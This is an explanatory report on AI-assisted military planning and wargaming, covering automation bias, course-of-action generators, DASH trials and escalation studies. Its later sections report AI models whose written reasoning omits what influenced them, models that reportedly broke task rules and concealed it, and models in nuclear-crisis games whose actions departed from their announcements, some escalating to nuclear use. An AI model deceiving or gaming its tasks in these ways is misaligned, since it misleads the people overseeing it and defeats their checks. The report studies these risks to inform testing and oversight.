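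### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies, while algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is good.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn studied both with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their own. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

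People who were least familiar with AI switched their answers after its advice 19 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 29 per cent among people with moderate familiarity and fell to 22 per cent among the most familiar. People who got every practice round right switched 18 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right. Since half the advice was correct, switching measures reliance rather than error. The results still suggest that an officer who knows a little about AI may rely on it more than one who knows nothing.

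Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the civilians about 18 per cent, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences. The cadets also switched their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was extensively tested as when it was still in testing, while the civilians switched at almost the same rate in both cases. That is a reason to tell commanders how thoroughly the system making a recommendation has been tested.

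Cadets were apparently no better at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44 per cent of the trials counted, and civilians in 45 per cent. These figures probably overstate distrust, because the total seems to include cases where the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to change. The number of cadet trials counted, 516, is almost exactly the number of easier trials in which cadets received any AI advice. The experiment also tested students on recognising aircraft, which is very different from a brigade commander's choice between two plans.

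Distrusting a correct system and over-trusting a faulty one have both killed people. In 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner and shot it down. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn add that the units' established practice was to default to the automated settings. This kind of over-trust comes from an organisation's procedures, so a better explanation on the screen may not change it.

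As an agent becomes more reliable, its remaining errors can become harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. A staff could counter this in exercises by including some recommendations they know are bad. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a declaration on military AI that calls for training users to understand a system's limits, so that they are less prone to automation bias.

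### Fluent reasons from a language model

A language model can give reasons for the southern crossing in seconds, in the style of a good staff officer, but those reasons may not be what produced the recommendation. The model generates an explanation in the same way as any other text, and training tends to favour explanations that people find convincing. Nothing ensures that the explanation matches the calculations behind the recommendation. Reasoning the model writes before answering can affect the answer, but so can information that the reasoning never mentions.

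Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025 and were answering exam questions, so the rates may differ for a current model planning a military operation.

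A model's written reasons for a plan could easily omit something that influenced its recommendation. Suppose the staff give the model files that include a remark by the division commander favouring the southern option. The model recommends the south and cites ferry capacity and the state of the roads. The staff can check whether the remark influenced it by deleting the remark and running the model several more times. If the model now usually recommends the north, the remark mattered even though the model didn't cite it.

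### Who answers for the decision

The commander remains accountable for the crossing even if an agent proposed it. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025) is based on interviews with defence practitioners, legal experts and people leading the adoption of AI. It lists legal accountability, the limits of the technology and the involvement of private companies among the main difficulties of bringing AI into British battlefield command. The study predicts that AI will change command posts, operating concepts and military identity, and that its integration won't be linear. If so, armed forces will have to decide who on a reorganised staff should challenge the agent.

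The rules for acting on AI recommendations are also unsettled. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, notes that Australian doctrine doesn't yet set a standard for a soldier who acts on an AI recommendation from a coalition partner's tool with only seconds to decide. In Computer Weekly's *Military AI caught in tension between speed and control*, a retired senior British officer and industry figures argue that deploying military AI is an ethical imperative, but the article warns that problems in the technology could further reduce accountability.

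*Trust in AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that insisting on human control, the usual answer, is no longer an adequate way to build trust, given how widespread AI is becoming and how fast it is advancing. The Vincennes supports part of the argument, since people were in control and made the wrong choice. A commander's approval also means little without the time and information to refuse. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used AI to get information to senior commanders in minutes, instead of the hours or days it had once taken. The river commander has up to six hours, enough to question a plan if the staff have prepared the answers.

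Accountability can encourage commanders to over-trust the agent, because one who follows it and fails can point to the recommendation, while one who overrules it and fails has to explain why. Armed forces could reduce that pressure by recording what the commander knew and asked at the time, and judging either choice on that record.

### What a usable explanation contains

The commander doesn't need an account of the network's millions of values. A usable explanation has to give the plan's assumptions, the enemy response it expects, the point at which it fails, and the runner-up. For the southern crossing, one page could hold all of this:

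| Part | Southern crossing |
|---|---|
| Assumptions | The ferry carries four companies a round. Red has 10 companies and follows its doctrine. Nobody has checked the simulated ferry losses against real crossings. |
| Expected enemy response | Red sends its reserve north after the feint, in 90 per cent of simulated crossings. |
| Point of failure | The chance that the reserve goes north falls below 50 per cent. |
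| Runner-up | Cross at both sites, with a 50 per cent chance of success wherever the reserve goes. |

An explanation of a recommended plan starts with its assumptions because a wrong one can make everything after it worthless. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* retells a joke about this from James Willbanks, a military historian at the US Army's staff college. In the joke, Pentagon officials in 1967 feed a computer the numbers of ships, tanks, helicopters and guns, and ask when the United States will win in Vietnam. The answer is "You won in 1965". A list of assumptions would have shown that the calculation covered only what the officials could count.

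The point of failure comes from the search tree. If Red sends its reserve north with probability $q$, the southern plan succeeds with probability

$$0.8q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.2 + 0.6q$$

which equals the runner-up's 50 per cent when $q$ is one half. If the commander also values vehicles as the staff's score does, and the vehicle figures stay the same, the southern plan needs $q$ to be about 72 per cent. The commander can compare either figure with the intelligence officer's own estimate.

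Comparing the recommended plan with the runner-up shows a commander why the AI didn't choose the other plan. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) included this kind of question in a StarCraft II study, where participants could pick an action and ask why the agent had or hadn't taken it. In the river example, crossing at both sites lowers expected success by 24 points, although that plan doesn't depend on Red's reserve.

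Knowing where a plan could fail also tells the commander what to watch for. Suppose the feint starts at hour 0 and the southern battalions don't have to load until hour 12. If drone footage still shows Red's reserve in place by then, the commander can have the staff rerun the search from the current situation, using the crossing at both sites as the baseline that any new plan must improve on.

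## Using a language model instead of a trained player

So far, somebody has had to build an agent or a search program for the river crossing. The staff could instead describe the ground, the brigade, the reports on Red and the division's orders to a language model in ordinary English, and a minute later they would have three courses of action with reasons for each. Many of the obstacles to using game-playing agents come from training the agent or from turning an operation into a game, so a planner that needs neither might avoid them.

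### From description to plan

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text comes next. Its training text includes field manuals, campaign histories and discussions of wargames, and the model can apply some of this to a new situation. The staff steer it through the prompt, the text they give it before it answers. In the river example, the prompt might contain a page of doctrine, the ferry's capacity, the location of all 12 companies and a request for several different plans.

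The plans are untested text at this point. In a fuller system, other software translates each plan into simulator commands, runs the simulation and returns the results as text. These might show that Blue took the bridge in 61 of 100 runs and lost most of its vehicles on the second ferry trip. The model then revises the plan. On the staff's 100 machines, running five plans 100 times each would take 50 minutes, so about seven rounds of testing and revision would fit into the six hours between orders, whereas running a million crossings to train a player would take 69 days.

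### COA-GPT

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) tested an early planner of this kind at the US Army Research Laboratory, using versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The scenario was *TigerClaw*, the StarCraft II battle in which Blue attacks across a dry river bed. The prompt summarised the standard forms of attack and defence and gave the type and position of all 16 friendly and 17 enemy units. The model had to command each friendly unit either to move to a point and fight anything on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit. Each unit then followed its command until the battle ended.

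Each version of the system wrote five plans, and each plan ran ten times. The score was the usual *TigerClaw* reward, which adds or subtracts 10 points for each crossing, retreat and loss. Without human help, the version that used only text scored higher on average than the reinforcement learning agents previously trained for the scenario. The best of those agents had needed 112,000 simulated battles of training. A version that also received a map image did about as well as the trained agents. After two rounds of human comments, the best version scored 3.4 per cent below a human expert who had played the scenario 15 times.

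Fifty runs per version provide less evidence than fifty independent trials would. Goecks and Waytowich point out that this StarCraft II scenario involves little chance, so most of the variation came from differences between the five plans. Much of the final plan also came from the human comments. In the second comment, the human told the model to send only the scout to the northern bridge and to split the other ground units into two groups that would advance on the enemy artillery.

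COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods, possibly because it gave orders only once while the human and the trained agents could react throughout the battle. The score also obscured how serious these losses were. A unit that crosses and then dies earns 10 points and loses 10, so it counts the same as a unit that never moved, though a brigade commander would not see those outcomes as equal.

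The test shows that a model from 2023 could write a workable plan in seconds when it was given the location of every enemy unit. It gives little evidence about planning against a hidden or thinking opponent, because Red's units followed a script, holding fixed positions or flying a set patrol.

### What the model makes easier

The clearest advantage is that COA-GPT needed no training battles. Goecks and Waytowich also say that, unlike the trained agents, it can plan for different forces or terrain without retraining, but they tested it in only one scenario.

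The model also doesn't need a list of possible orders. It can suggest a decoy bridge even if no designer thought of one. But the staff can't use a simulator without decoy bridges to test whether Red would fall for one. COA-GPT could simulate its plans only because it wrote them using two commands that the game already supported.

Objectives are easier to state with a language model. A commander can ask for the bridge, a brigade fit to fight and an undamaged town without assigning points to any of them. If the division changes its orders at hour 30, the staff can type in the new ones without retraining the model. However, the model still has to trade one aim against another, and the staff may not notice how it does so.

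Lamparth, Corso and colleagues show how this can go wrong in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). They had OpenAI models simulate teams of US presidential advisers in a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. Some briefings included the president's priorities, in order: protecting American service members, limiting damage to the fleet and avoiding escalation. Given these priorities, GPT-3.5 chose to fire at Chinese vessels more often, and GPT-4 was less likely to hold fire until fired upon. The models may have put protecting service members ahead of avoiding escalation, as instructed, but a president who had asked them to avoid escalation might not have expected more shooting. Newer models may follow such instructions better.

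Text also makes up for some of the missing data, because a language model can draw on accounts of many river crossings without 971,000 recorded games of this one. But it may repeat history when it should be planning. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describe a set of Napoleonic wargames played by AI in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. They call this "reciting" rather than reasoning. A model playing Red at the river might likewise follow a well-known Soviet manual that Red's officers abandoned years ago.

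### What the model leaves unsolved

A better planner doesn't make the combat model more accurate. Seven rounds of five plans would give the staff 35 plans to choose from. If each really succeeded half the time, the independent 8-point simulator errors assumed earlier would be enough to make the best-looking plan appear to succeed about 67 per cent of the time. Some designs also use a language model for part of the adjudication. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) used fixed rules to change each nation's military strength and other figures, but had GPT-3.5 write the summary of each day's consequences. Such a summary can read well even if the consequences it describes would not happen in a real crisis.

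Language models can also exploit flaws in their tasks. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, cites OpenAI models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and warns that a model facing an impossible task may break the rules and conceal that it did so. If a model cheated in 1 per cent of planning runs at the river, the chance of at least one case in fifty runs would be about 39 per cent. At a rate of 4 per cent, it would be about 87 per cent. An agent trained by reinforcement learning can exploit only the moves its designer allows, whereas a language model with access to the simulator's files might edit them to lower the ferry losses.

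Deception remains a problem too. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both players announced an action and separately chose one, which could differ from the announcement. In one game, GPT-5.2 mostly showed restraint for 18 turns, sometimes after threatening stronger action. Gemini noted the gap between GPT-5.2's words and actions and predicted a conventional mobilisation on turn 19, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign.

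Claude Sonnet 4 misled its opponents in a different way. At low levels of escalation, its actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. At higher levels, it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. Payne found that opponents failed to adjust, although the record they received showed the pattern. A model that deceives well can therefore still be easy to deceive. At the river, Red might fool such a model by moving its reserve noisily for several nights and then using it on the fifth.

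It is also hard to make a model play a particular enemy. Lamparth and colleagues found that describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices. Newer models' choices do vary with the country they are advising. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of eight models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use most often when the country was North Korea. This does not show that North Korea's leaders would make the same choices.

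A language model makes an adapting enemy partly easier to handle, because the staff can describe Red's new drone in a paragraph and the model can plan around it at once. But Red can also study the model. The attackers who beat the Go program KataGo practised against a frozen copy of it, and Red may be able to buy access to the same version of a commercial language model that Blue uses.

| Obstacle | Verdict | Why |
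|---|---|---|
| Too many possible orders | Eases | The model needs no list, but a simulator can test only the orders it supports |
| Simulated experience | Avoids | Planning needs no training games, though testing the plans still takes simulator time |
| Unvalidated combat model | Leaves | A plan can still win because the simulator is wrong |
| Exploiting flaws | Leaves | A model may break the rules of a task instead of solving it |
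| Unclear objectives | Eases | Commanders can state aims in words, but the trade-offs may be hard to see |
| Hidden information and deception | Leaves | COA-GPT knew every enemy position, and models in Payne's games misread one another |
| An enemy that adapts | Eases | New weapons need only a description, but Red can look for the model's weaknesses |
| Scarce data | Eases | Text supplies general knowledge, but not reliable knowledge of a particular enemy |
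| A commander who wants reasons | Eases | The model explains itself fluently, though its stated reasons may not be the real ones |

### Escalation in simulated crises

A language model advising a higher headquarters can recommend a nuclear strike, while an agent trained only on river crossings can't, because the orders it can give don't include one. Rivera and colleagues tested five models by having each play eight invented nations at once for 14 simulated days. Every day, each nation chose from 27 actions, which ranged from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of three opening situations ten times per model.

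De-escalation scored −2, posturing 4, violent escalation 28 and nuclear escalation 60. In the neutral opening, where no attack had taken place, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. No model's escalation fell significantly over the 14 days from any opening. Nuclear attacks were rare among models trained to follow human preferences. In the neutral opening, they made up 0.21 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions and none of GPT-4's or Claude 2.0's, but 7 per cent of the actions of a version of GPT-4 without that training.

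Simple changes can reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, partly repeated the experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B. Making its word choices less random cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their evidence comes from one model and one opening scenario. The game also didn't measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a nation that gave in to every demand could have received a very low escalation score.

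Payne's 2026 games produced far more nuclear use. The three models played 21 games with 329 turns, choosing from a 30-step ladder that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent included threats of a strategic nuclear strike. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the game's random accidents escalated lesser nuclear actions by GPT-5.2.

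Deadlines appeared to change GPT-5.2's play a great deal. It won no games without a deadline and usually stopped at nuclear posturing, but it won 75 per cent of games with one and used nuclear weapons in all of them. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not account for the whole change.

Jensen and colleagues, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, asked language models for single decisions instead of having them play whole games. Eight models each answered 9,514 questions five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, they chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8 and 23 per cent of the time. They chose actual use much less often. Gemini chose it most, at 1.9 per cent.

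These rates differ greatly from Payne's 95 per cent partly because a game gives the players many chances to use nuclear weapons. In Payne's games, the two sides together made about 31 choices on average. If each choice independently carried a 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, 45 per cent of games would include it. The remaining difference could come from the models, the scenarios or the way each side responds to the other.

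### Where the escalation comes from

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the training text. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and relatively few describe how to accept a defeat or end a limited nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on adversaries believing them, and officials' private doubts rarely reach the training text.

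League and Dawson suspect that the design of Payne's games affected the results. They had AI players handle a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states. When the players set their own aims, they avoided war, even after one state, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. Each version had only a few runs. The players could also write any move they liked, while those in Payne's games chose from a menu, so League and Dawson can't tell which difference mattered.

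Neither explanation is enough by itself. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline than in games without one, even though it had learned from the same text, so the situation must matter. But the eight models in the benchmark gave different answers to the same questions, so the model matters too. The language of the prompt can also have an effect. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Jensen et al., 2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

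League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model and one scenario, varying only whether the players set their own goals and whether they choose from a menu. This would cost little and could separate the effects of those two differences in their own test. For a military staff, the version with an assigned goal is the relevant one, because a division gives its brigades their objectives. If explicit objectives cause escalation, planners will face it routinely.

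### Whether a model can stand in for a human player

Lamparth and colleagues compared their simulated advisers with 214 national security experts, who played the same crisis in 48 teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions at rates that did not differ statistically significantly from the experts', compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The more capable models were less like the experts on this measure. The simulated team discussions also had little of the disagreement found in real teams.

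Cohen doubts that language models will ever replace human players in a matrix wargame, where players propose actions and argue about whether they would work. Cohen argues that such games are usually meant to study how people reach decisions, and that the final result matters less. A language model pursues the goal it has been given, while people also bring grudges, loyalties and a wish to survive. People also forget things, so a model that remembers more than any official could does not represent one well. Cohen adds that a player must keep secrets and obey the rules, and cites the Hugging Face break-in as a reason to doubt that models will do either.

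Some of these differences may be fixable. Designers can withhold information that a real official would have forgotten, although they would first need to know what people forget. The failed attempts to make models act like pacifists and sociopaths suggest that grudges are harder to imitate, but those models are now more than two years old.

League and Dawson had offered a better reply a month earlier. They argue that an AI player should be compared with human play, which is itself inconsistent and hard to control, rather than with perfection. They also expect human-AI teams to make more of the decisions in future crises. A wargame about such a team has to include the AI, so they want wargaming to study "decision-maker cognition" instead of human cognition alone.

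This reply justifies using an AI player to represent an AI adviser. It doesn't show that an AI player can represent a human minister, which is Cohen's main point. Comparing the model with human players could show that, but running the model repeatedly can't. League and Dawson acknowledge that every copy of a model has the same biases, so a thousand runs may give a precise but wrong answer. At the river, a language model could usefully play Red when the staff want to find weaknesses in the plan. To predict what Red's commander will do, they need evidence about that commander.

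Panda and Reddie would keep people as the players and use language models for supporting work. A model could write scenarios, prepare answers to players' questions, suggest enemy responses and search hundreds of pages of notes after the game. Mistakes in this work matter less because people can check it before it affects a decision.

### Thunderforge

US commands are already trying language-model planning on a larger scale through Thunderforge, a project of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. The project has involved the commands responsible for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page that promises results from the project, advertises AI agents for intelligence, operations, planning and training staff.

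The 36 per cent saving in planning time is the contractor's own claim. It would cut a six-hour planning cycle at the river to under four hours, but it doesn't measure whether the plans were better. Outside checks are scarce, and *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* notes that secrecy and commercial restrictions limit what the public can learn about how well such systems work.

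Staff could use some of the time saved to check whether the model gives the same advice when asked again. In the benchmark that Scale AI helped produce, all five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. If staff asked the same question about the river five times and got three plans to cross in the south and two in the north, the commander would know that a single answer had made the choice look more certain than it was.

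## Testing whether plans hold outside the simulator

Faster planning helps the commander only if the plans work. The southern crossing succeeded in 74 per cent of simulated runs, but those runs used the same simulator in which the search found the plan. The staff need evidence from outside that simulator, and five tests can supply it. Running the cheapest tests first can eliminate weak plans before troops rehearse them at a river.

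| Test | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen scenarios | The planner copes with situations its developers didn't prepare it for | Whether the combat model is right about any of them |
| Altered parameters | The plan doesn't hang on one doubtful number | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| A different simulator | The plan doesn't rely on a flaw found only in the first simulator | Errors that both simulators share |
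| A human Red team, free to play as it likes | Thinking opponents found no answer in the time they had | Whether the real enemy thinks as they do |
| A live exercise | Real troops can carry out the orders in time | Losses under fire |

Testing in unseen scenarios evaluates the planner, while the other four tests evaluate a particular plan. The choice of scenarios can reverse the result. In *WGSR-Bench* (2025), a language-model agent won about 40 per cent of its games across 13 scenarios on a wargaming platform called MiaoSuan, but its win rate ranged from 5 to 65 per cent depending on the scenario. In one scenario it lost every game against the program playing Red and won every game against the program playing Blue. Even if a planner succeeds in all of 20 unseen scenarios, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent.

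For a language model, the staff should vary the wording of the prompt as well as the numbers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* scripted nine rounds of a crisis in advance and let the model decide only the tenth, so that only the language of the prompt differed between runs. The staff could freeze the crossing at hour 30 in the same way. Renaming the river or listing the companies in another order should not change the recommendation, but halving the ferry's capacity probably should. If the planner gets either of these wrong in repeated runs, it is responding to something other than the situation.

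A live exercise can show how long a real ferry takes to load and which orders nobody can follow, much as the X-62A flights showed differences from the simulator. But the expensive tests are better at rejecting plans than at confirming them. A plan that succeeds half the time has a one-in-eight chance of winning three human games in a row, so three wins are weak evidence that a plan works. One loss can justify rejecting the plan if it reveals a countermove that Red could easily find.

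### IFPV and its simulated opponent

A simulated opponent that reacts to the plan is cheaper than a human Red team. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Zhengzhou University in China that writes plans and then tests them against such an opponent. Language-model agents turn a commander's intent into a plan for an air attack on a defended target. One agent proposes routes, another estimates each route's success, losses and time, and a third writes a timed list of actions. A rule-based checker sends the plan back if it breaks a limit, such as the ammunition available.

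The plan then runs in a two-dimensional simulator against air defences that predict where the aircraft will go and aim there. The attackers must follow the plan exactly, so they cannot raise the score by improvising. IFPV's plans succeeded 61 per cent of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came second of the five planners with 49 per cent, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking came last with 3 per cent.

The opponent seemed to matter as much as the planner. In the easier of two settings, Qwen's plans succeeded 4 per cent of the time against IFPV's opponent, but 67 per cent of the time when another language model, GLM-5, ran the defence. The 67 per cent is uncertain because every figure reported for that match-up is a multiple of one third, which suggests only three runs. Two successes in three are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10 to 99 per cent, but they would be very unlikely if the true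 rate were 4 per cent, so GLM-5 was probably a much weaker opponent. The same plans succeeded only 7 per cent of the time against a simpler opponent labelled "No_Brain", so a cleverer opponent isn't always harder to beat.

IFPV's opponent learned to predict movements from battles in the same simulator that scores the plans. Playing against it can show that a plan is too predictable, but not that the simulator's hit rates are wrong.

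### Human opponents and the Mindgame tournament

The US Marine Corps has begun a much larger test with people. In October 2026 it announced the "Mindgame Tournament", in which service members, government civilians and defence contractors play against an AI in *Command Professional Edition*, the military version of *Command*. Harper (2026) reports in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* that the games involve drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The company Strategy Robot built the AI, which uses game theory to generate courses of action and adapt them during play. After each game, players can question a language model about their decisions.

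The tournament was due to start on 1 December 2026 and runs until 1 April 2027. No results had appeared by 5 December.

Four months may give people time to find weaknesses, especially if they can play repeatedly and share what they learn. But the AI is the adversary, so the tournament tests how well it plays Red. To test a Blue plan made by the AI, the staff would have to have humans play Red. Even if the AI wins every game, *Command*'s combat model will have determined which ships sank.

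Testing a plan against human players is expensive. CSIS estimates that a typical analytical wargame for the US government costs hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. The staff at the river can afford a small version, in which two officers who had no part in the planning command Red's 10 companies for an afternoon and try to make the plan fail. They need to be free to take actions the simulator doesn't offer, such as opening the dam, with an umpire to judge the results. The test loses most of its value if Blue's planners can veto Red's moves, as the organisers of Millennium Challenge in effect did.

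### DASH-2: ten plans in eight seconds

In 2025 the US Air Force compared human and machine planners in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). After the first experiment, the Air Force said AI had made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

DASH-2 took place in Las Vegas that summer. Six companies and one in-house team had two weeks to build tools that choose the best available weapon for a given target. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude says that people wrote three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI wrote 10 in about eight seconds. Not all of the AI's plans would have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives the example that a tool might pick a weapon with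 an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

The official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, sounds more favourable, describing the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". The two accounts can both be true, because people also make unworkable plans, and the article doesn't say how often they did. It also reports that one tool's recommendations were valid only 70 per cent of the time, though a single change to the algorithm would have raised that above 90 per cent.

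The speed figures are harder to reconcile. According to the official article, machines generate 30 times more options than people. Claude's figures give about three times as many plans per batch and 400 times as many per second. The two accounts may use different measures, such as one tool's output and the average of all seven, but neither explains its calculation.

Large numbers of plans also take a long time to check. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At 70 per cent validity, 1,800 of 6,000 would be faulty, and an officer who checked one a minute would need 100 hours to check them all. Claude proposed keeping a person in the loop for the foreseeable future. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, argues that human oversight doesn't remove the dangers of military AI. The errors in DASH-2 support Keating's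 point, since Claude described them as subtle, and a hurried officer could easily miss a mismatch between a sensor and the weather.

### DASH-3: 97 per cent against 48

DASH-3 followed in September 2025, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. The tasks were broader and included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, again an official account, reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, of which 48 per cent were "viable and tactically valid". AI tools could produce them in under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans met that standard.

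Seven teams built tools, six from industry and one from the Air Force's battle lab. Press reports of six tools count only the companies. The Air Force published no scores for the other tools, so the result doesn't show that AI planners in general beat people. Picking the best of seven also makes the winner look better than it is. If all seven tools had a 90 per cent chance of producing a workable plan and each submitted 30 plans, the top score would average about 97 per cent through luck alone. But that effect is too small to explain the gap to 48 per cent.

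The Air Force scored the plans itself, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. Neither account names the scorers, reports whether they knew which plans came from machines, or describes an enemy that reacted. The simulation couldn't fully include bad weather, so organisers had to announce it by hand through events such as airfield closures. The 97 per cent figure is therefore the share of plans the scorers found workable, not the chance that a plan would succeed.

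Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately put the human planners under stress and given them unfamiliar problems. Most of the planners had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. They also worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing material, but the company behind the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the text for the software beforehand. A brigade receiving partly garbled reports by radio may not have time for that preparation.

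Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of producing an executable plan. If software did each step correctly 97 per cent of the time, and nobody caught its errors, only about 67 per cent of plans would be free of errors. DASH-3 is still good evidence that a well-prepared tool can write workable plans faster than people working under pressure outside their specialism. Experienced planners with familiar problems might have done much better than 48 per cent.

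### NATO's trial of an AI umpire

A test can also fail because the adjudicator makes mistakes. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes an experiment on 28 November 2025 that tried language models as players, assistants and adjudicators in a wargame called *Frontlines of Rasputitsa*. When AI ran the whole game alone, the story was coherent but the models made "critical procedural failures". When people took part, the AI taught the rules well but applied them less accurately.

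The organisers then rewrote the rules in a structured format and tried again. The centre reports that rule compliance and clarity of adjudication improved significantly, but gives no figures. Repeating the test with an unfamiliar game would show whether the method works more widely.

The failures in the AI-only game are worrying because they can be hard to notice in a coherent story. If an AI umpire lets Blue's ferry make two trips in a round when the rules allow one, the account of the crossing may still read well, and the plan will pass a test it should have failed.

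### A safety case for wargames with language models

Matlin and Riedl (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, argue that no wargame using language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. In engineering, a safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Matlin and Riedl's concern is that in an open-ended game a model's words can determine both what a player attempts and what then happens. They name five ways such a game can fail. At the river, the failures might look like this:

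| Failure | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Decision laundering | The division already wants the southern site, and cites the game as independent support |
| Adjudication opacity | The model rules that a ferry sank, and nobody can find out why |
| Role collapse | One model plays both sides, and its Red starts to reason like Blue |
| Escalation through adjudication | The umpire describes a few shells as a major bombardment, and both sides respond to that |
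| Failure of strategic imagination | No player thinks of the dam |

Matlin and Riedl argue that ordinary benchmarks can't show that a model is safe for this use, and that a wargame isn't a safety case either. They would use open-ended games to stress-test any model that might influence decisions, which is roughly what the escalation studies did. An article in War on the Rocks also accepts games played entirely by language models as a way to study the models themselves.

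The work and money needed for a safety case would depend on the use. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) ties the amount of auditing a simulation needs to the claim it supports, how open-ended the simulation is and what is at stake. Suppose the staff want to know whether five design choices, such as the prompt's wording and how much each player remembers, affect the result. Three settings for each choice give 243 combinations, and running each combination 50 times would take the staff's 100 machines about 20 hours. Experts would then need about 120 hours to read one run in every hundred, at an hour per run. A few full human games for comparison could cost more than a million dollars. The staff would have to repeat much of this work whenever the supplier changed the model.

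No brigade could do that testing between two sets of orders. An army would have to gather evidence in peacetime that the AI is reliable for a class of uses, such as suggesting river crossings that officers then test, and leave the staff to check each specific plan.

One objection to requiring safety cases for machines is that human wargames, including misleading ones, have shaped policy for more than a century without them. The stricter standard could leave a commander relying on a human game that nobody has checked either. But people at a table can challenge an umpire's ruling at once, whereas a model can repeat a bad ruling in a thousand games overnight. Even where a full safety case isn't feasible, the staff can log every ruling and the rule behind it, which takes little effort and would at least make opaque adjudication much easier to catch.

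### A checklist for accepting or rejecting a plan

Rejecting a machine's plan usually means acting on another plan, which may have been tested less. Decision-makers should therefore ask the same questions about both.

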